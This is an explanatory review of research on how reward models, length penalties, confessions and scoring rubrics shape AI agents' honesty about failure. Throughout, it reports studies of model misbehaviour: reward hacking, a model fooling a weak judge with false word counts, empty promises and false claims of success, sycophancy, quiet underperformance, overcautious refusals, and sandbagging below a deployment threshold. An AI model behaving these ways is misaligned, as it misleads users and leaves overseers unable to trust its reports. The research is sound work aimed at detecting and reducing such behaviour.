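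Lamparth and colleagues then tried a length penalty in real training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on general requests, using a reward model from the Skywork family. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens, and ran each version with four random seeds.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
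| Accuracy on trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence in its trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The AUROC here is the chance that the model states more confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty seems to have caused the decline. Tests of whether the model gave in when a user questioned its answer showed no clear change.

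The rise in confidence is small, but the more serious problem is that the model was wrong much more often and its confidence did not fall. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 41% runs from 29% to 52%, and most of the changes at 4 points could be noise. The experiment also used only one model, one reward model and one set of training requests.

The explanation is less certain than the result. Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the reward model gave confident answers higher scores in these runs. They rely on earlier findings that reward models do this and give lower scores to correct answers that are hedged. They also didn't count refusals, so the drop in accuracy could have come from the model saying "I don't know" more often, which would be a very different result for honesty. The rise in stated confidence makes this less likely but doesn't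 rule it out.

There is some evidence that refusals can increase. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues, who trained three other models with a similar penalty and found that the models still exploited the reward through overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples but didn't compare how often models refused with and without the penalty.

In another study cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Wang and colleagues tested the same Skywork reward model. They rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a strong LLM judge's preferences. Of the 17 features tested, the reward model favoured 10 that the judge disliked, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from an official. A reward model like this could favour reply B's detailed plan even if length had no effect on its scores.

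### Why ordinary tests can miss the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can always distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the bias elsewhere or lowered quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The effect of a correction also depends on what the model being trained tends to write, which a fixed set of answers doesn't show.

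They found a related problem with a correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all requests were pooled. But training and best-of-N sampling compare answers to the same request, and among those answers the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In one reward model, a mild bias toward longer answers (a correlation of +0.09) became a stronger bias toward shorter ones (−0.23).

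A, B, D and S are all replies to the same request, so the pooled figure would be weak evidence of how the corrected reward model ranks them.

In this test, the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each AlpacaEval request. The quality of the chosen answers fell with two reward models, rose with two and hardly changed with the fifth. A method by Fein and colleagues removes a length-related pattern from the reward model's internal activations. It weakened the correlation among answers to the same request in all five reward models and improved the chosen answers in four. Some researchers worked on both that method and this test.

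Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough about other features after training to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model in best-of-N sampling or a short training run, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) together. For an agent, the equivalent would be to count admissions, promises and false claims of success before and after the correction.

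### When a short promise still wins

A length correction can't change whether S beats A, because both are 20 words long. Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that tone gives S a small advantage. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each model's answers and added tone to the style-control regression. After controlling for length and formatting, positive answers still did better, and neutral or negative ones did worse. The coefficient was +0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. S thanks the user and sounds keen to help, while A is plain and factual, which counts as neutral in this scheme.

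In direct comparisons that didn't control for length, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Some of this preference may be for answers that solve the problem, which can be cheerful, while answers that bring bad news often sound flat or apologetic. The votes don't separate the effect of tone from the effect of solving the problem.

Short replies may also be more agreeable. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the post. Telling someone they are wrong probably takes more explanation than agreeing with them. Rewarding brevity could therefore favour agreement, although sycophancy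 didn't clearly rise in the training experiment above.

Length corrections still help because they remove B's advantage in length, which may be larger than its advantage in tone. But a developer who corrected only for length could end up with an agent that makes the same empty promises in fewer words.

### When the correction punishes useful detail

Developers also want shorter replies because long ones cost more to produce. In Nolan (2026), *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, says that developers push models to be concise to save money, and that models pushed too hard quietly start doing less than the user asked.

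A penalty that is too strong can also discourage good failure reports. The table applies three corrections to the made-up scoring rule:

| Reply | No correction | Length term removed | 0.5 points off per 100 words | 1 point off per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (long, honest) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| B (long, empty promise) | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| A (short, honest) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
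| S (short, empty promise) | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Subtracting half a point per 100 words puts both honest replies ahead of both promises, with D first. At one point per 100 words, A ranks above D despite D's useful detail. Removing the length term makes A and D tie, because under this rule D's extra information raises its score only by making the reply longer.

Under this rule, any penalty between about 0.14 and 0.86 points per 100 words puts A, B and D in the right order. A real developer wouldn't know those limits, which would differ between reward models. If a reward model already penalizes long answers, the best penalty might be zero.

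Results from training on mathematics are milder than those of Lamparth and colleagues. Two researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with a penalty that applied only to correct answers:

reward = accuracy × (1 − α × logistic(z))

Accuracy is 1 or 0, α sets the strength of the penalty, and z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer's length exceeds the average for correct answers to the same problem. A wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, so the penalty never directly rewards a shorter report of failure.

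The trained model took more shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained one, it was right 84% of the time, down from 94% before training. In half of its wrong answers, it had checked whole paragraphs instead of single words. In two coding tasks, a version trained with a stronger penalty made the important changes but often left out existing code that it should have copied. A judge reading its reasoning found no sign of the decision to omit this code. These gaps resemble the unread files in OverclaimBench, though on a much smaller scale.

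On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, this model and two others refused curtly more often and with an explanation less often, while the total number of refusals changed only slightly. Dropping the explanation is much like replacing D with A, although refusing to help with fraud isn't the same as failing at a task.

The researchers found no severe side effects. The penalised models became more likely to acknowledge in their reasoning that they had relied on a hint in the question. In responses to 100 real chat requests, a judge saw no obvious change in the amount of confident misinformation. One possible reason these results differ from Lamparth and colleagues' is that an automatic check of a maths answer doesn't reward confidence or a pleasant tone, so the models gained nothing from either during training. However, all the models were small, and the training covered only maths.

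### The limit on Claude Code's replies

A developer can also ask for shorter replies without retraining the model. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After users complained about the tool, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions one at a time. In one test, the limit caused a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

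Nolan connects this episode to an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions by Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, who concluded that the tool had become "lazy". In Anthropic's account, the word limit played a smaller role. The company was already investigating complaints in early March, about six weeks before it introduced the limit. It blames the earlier problems on a lower default level of reasoning, introduced on 4 March, and a bug that, from 26 March, repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning.

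The 3% drop shows that a limit on what a model writes can affect the quality of its work, and that weeks of testing can miss this. The drop was in general performance, so it doesn't show whether the limit made Claude Code less honest about failure. The limit has an exception for tasks that need more detail. If the agent didn't apply it to a failed task, it would have to cut more than a third of reply D's 160 words.

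## How can scoring give an honest failure report its due?

A developer can score the truth of a report separately from the work, penalize a false answer more than an admission, or cancel a reply's points if it misleads the user. In small experiments, rewards of this kind have made models admit more, but some have also made them stop trying or report faults that weren't there. None of the experiments scored replies like A and B, and every method needs an evaluator that can tell a true report from a false one.

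### Scoring the report on its own

An outcome reward gives all four invoice replies zero, while an evaluator scoring overall quality may let a pleasant tone offset a false promise. Yang and colleagues instead propose two scores, one for the work and one for how well the agent's claims match the record of that work.

To test the reporting score, Yang and colleagues would keep the record the same and compare three reports: one that overstates the work, one that describes it faithfully, and one that hedges too much. The task score should be the same for all three, while the reporting score should differ. They have not yet run this test.

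They include the over-hedged report because penalising only false claims encourages agents to leave things out. In one SWE-chat session, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a chart button, it had only imported the supporting code. A faithful correction still lists the places that have the tooltip and says that the chart button doesn't. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the falsehood, but it would hide the progress the agent had made.

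The invoice task needs a small change to show this, because an agent that opened nothing has no work to understate. Suppose it opened 30 of the 40 invoices, entered them correctly and found the other ten locked:

| Report | Text | Task score | Reporting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | "All 40 invoices are in the spreadsheet." | 0.75 | Low |
| Faithful | "The spreadsheet has 30 invoices. The other ten are password-locked." | 0.75 | High |
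| Over-hedged | "I had trouble with the files, so please don't rely on the spreadsheet." | 0.75 | Low |

A user who believed the over-hedged report might type in all 40 invoices by hand, although 30 were already done.

Yang and colleagues list eleven kinds of unfaithful claim about what an agent did, what its work achieves or how a technology behaves. None is a promise of later work, so reply B would need a further rule. Its reporting score would have to reflect whether the reply discloses the failure and whether the agent can keep its promise, which depends on the facts about its runtime discussed earlier.

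Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker that could supply the reporting score. It uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims, compare each one with the record and explain its verdict. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same record and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already checked.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
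|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Share of unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

F1 combines the two rates in the lower rows into one number, and macro-F1 averages it over faithful and unfaithful claims. The percentages imply that FaithDetector missed about 63 unfaithful claims and raised about 42 false alarms, compared with 195 and 78 for the baseline.

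In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the list had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this and the baseline didn't. FaithDetector was too strict about another report, which said that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not confirmed it.

Such false alarms could hurt detailed reports most. FaithDetector flagged about 2.2% of faithful claims. Reply D makes roughly ten checkable claims and Reply A makes three, so if false alarms are independent, D has a 20% chance of at least one and A has a 7% chance. A penalty for any flagged claim would therefore favour A over D, much as a length penalty does. Scoring the share of claims that are true would avoid this, but an agent could then hide one serious falsehood among many trivial truths.

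### Rewarding a confession

Even with separate scores, the agent has to write a single message that both pleases the user and reports its failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which the model reported its failures in a second message.

After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, it received a system message requesting a confession. In the confession, the model listed the instructions its answer should have followed, reported whether it had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession for honesty, and this score never affected the reward for the answer. A model that cheated could therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and also be rewarded for admitting it.

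In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, not just those that broke the instructions. The model would then have left about 9% of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it misbehaved half the time, but 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. The average alone doesn't show how far a developer can trust a confession that reports no misbehaviour.

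OpenAI also trained a model with a deliberately weak judge, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. During the same training, its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly every failure to follow the word counts.

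Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this happened because honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, cheating has the higher expected reward. Even if a false confession also has a 50% chance of tricking its judge, an honest one has a higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

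The argument is stronger for admissions than for denials. If a model admits that it cheated in a particular line of code, the judge only has to check that line, but if the model claims that it followed every instruction, the judge has to check the whole answer, which is the problem that confessions were meant to avoid. A model could also admit a minor fault and leave out a serious one. If it learned which faults the judge tends to miss, it could score higher by denying them than by confessing.

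OpenAI's tests showed little sign of this. Almost all the missing confessions came from genuine confusion, such as not realising that an answer was wrong. Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Training made the model more likely to report breaking an instruction when it had misbehaved, but made little difference when it had behaved well, so rewarding confessions didn't seem to cause many false ones.

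Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. They also warn that a model might answer the questions in a confession form honestly without revealing a problem that no one thought to ask about.

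In a confession after reply B, the agent might report that it had not opened the invoices and would not be running tomorrow. This would help a developer find empty promises, but the user would still be waiting for the spreadsheet. B would also keep any lead over A, because the confession doesn't affect the reply's score. If the developer lowered that score whenever the model confessed, this would discourage the model from confessing.

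### Making "I don't know" worth more than a wrong answer

A developer can change the score of the reply itself by penalising wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most benchmarks instead give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can only help. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a popular chatbot guessed three different titles for Kalai's PhD dissertation, all wrong.

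Under this scoring, a more careful model can look worse. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues also had four frontier models write two answers to each question and abstain if they disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy fell too, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject this improved method.

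The usual remedy gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. If the model has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ).

| λ | Answering pays if confidence is above | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

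A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer when λ is 1 and abstain when λ is 3. Kalai and colleagues point out that an error penalty of 3 creates the same incentive as giving 75% credit for abstaining and no penalty for errors. They recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, so that the model can guess or abstain accordingly.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers may not be enough to make models abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when the penalty was so large that they would have scored higher by never answering. Some models do respond to a stated rule. In Kalai and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini once the models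 were told that only correct answers earned credit and were invited to give a best guess.

Mohamadi and colleagues then used the penalty in training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With λ set to 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong. It abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so it had learned roughly which puzzles it could solve.

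On difficult mathematics problems, the larger Qwen3.5-4B gained less. The table includes some figures calculated from their results:

| λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | about 93% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

With λ at 1, the model lost about one correct answer per 100 problems and avoided five wrong ones. With λ at 10, it lost about 26 correct answers and avoided nine wrong ones. The higher setting could be worthwhile for drug doses, but probably not for homework.

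An abstention also makes it possible to get help. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each unanswered mathematics problem to a model trained with a lower penalty, ending with one that always answered. The combined system got 90% of the problems right, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem.

For the invoices, the same rule would give 1 point for a correct spreadsheet, 0 for A or D, and −λ for a false success or an empty promise. Unlike an outcome reward, it scores A above B even when every attempt fails. But recognising an admission is harder here than in those experiments, where the model had to write "I don't know". An evaluator that only checked for a spreadsheet might treat B as an abstention and give it the same 0 as A. The rule also gives A and D the same score, so it would need an addition to reward D's useful detail.

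### Cancelling the points for a misleading reply

A rubric can reward that detail. The developer lists criteria, an LLM judge checks each one, and the score is usually a weighted sum. With a weighted sum, an agent can make up for a missing admission by adding material that earns points on other criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows the damage this can do. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to give medical advice using rubrics with summed scores. An LLM judge then scored the answers on coverage (how many rubric points they earned on a medical benchmark) and appropriateness (how well they met separate criteria written by doctors). Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

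After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which required the answer not to bury its advice to see a doctor in verbose text. Length wasn't the underlying cause, though. Training with a lower length limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1.

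The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns points only if the answer meets all its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0.

Most of this gain seems to come from grouping the criteria. Without failure clauses, appropriateness was 34.5, and the 2.3-point difference is about the size of the variation between training runs. Having the judge give one score for the whole checklist worked equally well (36.7). All these versions still scored far below the untrained model's 54.1.

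The failure clauses had a clearer effect in an experiment without training. The researchers added an unnecessary high-risk medical test to answers and scored them again. The summed score rose by 0.3 points, while the ProRubric score fell by 5.8. When the original criteria were grouped without failure clauses, the score fell by only 1.4.

A made-up rubric for the invoices shows what a failure clause could add:

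| Criterion, 1 point each | A | B | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether the spreadsheet exists | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains the obstacle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Says what happens next | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Describes the spreadsheet's layout | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thanks the user | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum with a failure clause | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The clause cancels all the points if the reply leaves the user expecting work the agent can't deliver. B would otherwise tie with D and beat A, but the clause puts both honest replies ahead of both promises. D still gets credit for being more useful.

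The result depends on the clause covering the whole reply. In ProRubric, a clause cancels points only within its own group. If the first three criteria formed one group and the last two another, B would lose nothing for its false promise and keep 2 points for describing the layout and thanking the user. A would get 0, because it doesn't explain the obstacle or say what happens next. D would still score highest, with 3, but the agent would benefit only if it wrote something like D.

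*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same weakness in practice. The ProRubric model's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, because extra material could earn points in another group. Putting all the criteria into one group would prevent that, but when this was tried, the answers in about two thirds of the batches received identical rewards, so those batches provided no training signal.

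### Does credit for admitting failure reward giving up?

If an honest failure report earns points, an agent might stop trying and collect them. Whether this pays depends on when the agent can write the report. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point, an honest failure report earns c, and an attempt has a probability p of success. An agent that gives up at once earns c. One that tries first, and reports honestly if it fails, earns

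p + (1 − p)c = c + p(1 − c)

A model that tries and fails can still report the failure, so trying has a higher expected score than giving up at once, as long as it has some chance of success and success scores higher than the report. This makes a failure report safer to reward than "I don't know" on a quiz, where the model has to choose between answering and abstaining before it learns whether it was right.

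Trying loses its advantage if the penalty for an attempt is too large. With a 10% chance of success and no credit for the report, the agent should try unless the penalty exceeds 0.1 points. If the report earns 0.75 points, that limit drops to 0.025. A developer who rewards admissions while penalising long reasoning or extra tool calls could easily exceed it. Requiring the record to show a real attempt would help, although an agent might then make a few superficial attempts before giving up.

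An agent that can't tell whether it succeeded has the same problem as a model answering a quiz. When Mohamadi and colleagues set the penalty λ to 20 in the logic puzzles, the model abstained on everything. With λ at 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles about 80 steps into training, but on only 10% by step 300. A developer who stopped training early could have concluded that the penalty had ruined the model.

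Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, explain when this kind of collapse happens. If "I don't know" always scores b and a correct answer scores r, a model that is right with probability p scores p × r on average by answering. If b is larger than p × r, training makes abstention more common, and the model gets less practice at answering. The small model in their experiment on school mathematics started with p = 0.70, so by this rule, 75% credit for abstaining would push it towards never answering, unless it could tell which problems it would get right.

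If training raises p quickly enough, answering can start to earn more reward before the model stops doing it. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest rewarding checked attempts generously at first and cutting the reward after the model improves. They tested this on logic problems where the model could either prove its answer honestly or make an unchecked claim. At the lower reward, a model trained first at the higher one still gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time. A model trained at the lower reward from the start fell to 4–15% and had recovered to no more than 47% after 160 steps.

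Too large a reward for admitting faults can also lead models to report faults that don't exist. In another experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov, two models judged whether Python functions were correct or buggy. The answer "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed, while "correct" earned a smaller reward without any check. When the expected reward for "buggy" on faulty programs was twice the reward for "correct", the models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. When it was three times as high, they called about half of the correct programs buggy.

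The models received no reward for those false accusations, because no input makes a correct program fail. Training on faulty programs had changed their behaviour on correct ones. The equivalent for an agent would be to report failure after succeeding, even if the evaluator never rewarded that. The models were small and the reward was deliberately flawed, but the result suggests that a developer should also measure how often an agent reports failure on tasks it has completed.

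### Missed falsehoods and missing admissions

A checker that works well on existing reports may work less well once a model trains against it. FaithDetector misses 13% of unfaithful claims. If a developer used it to set rewards, those would be the only unfaithful claims not penalized, and training could make them more common. Yang and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade an imperfect detector, as the simulator in Qwen-AgentWorld learned to get high scores from its judge. The developer could check for this by having people, or a detector not used in training, review a sample of later reports.

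OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge had a more hopeful result, because the model fooled the judge with its answers but not with its confessions. Confessions about word counts are easy to check, though, since the judge can count a single sentence once the model points it out. To check a claim such as "I tried every file", the evaluator needs the agent's record. Without it, a false account of three failed attempts could score as high as reply D.

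A reward also can't bring back failure reports that the model has stopped writing, as programming experiments by Feng and colleagues showed. On their arithmetic task, a direct reward could create or restore failure reports while the model still wrote some, though they tried this with only one random seed. In the programming experiments, anchoring the model to its earlier behaviour could keep the reports available. But when the reward depended on whether the model claimed to have passed the tests, combining anchoring with a reward for reporting didn't reliably keep the reports accurate.

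A model that rarely admits failure may still be able to do so. When Feng and colleagues supplied the opening words of an admission to two 7B models that seldom admitted failure, the models acknowledged the failure in 97% and 100% of cases. A developer might be able to use such openings to produce new examples, check them against the record and train on the accurate ones before adding a reward. Requesting a confession could serve a similar purpose, since it makes the model write a report every time, but some of those reports would have to be honest for training to reinforce honesty.
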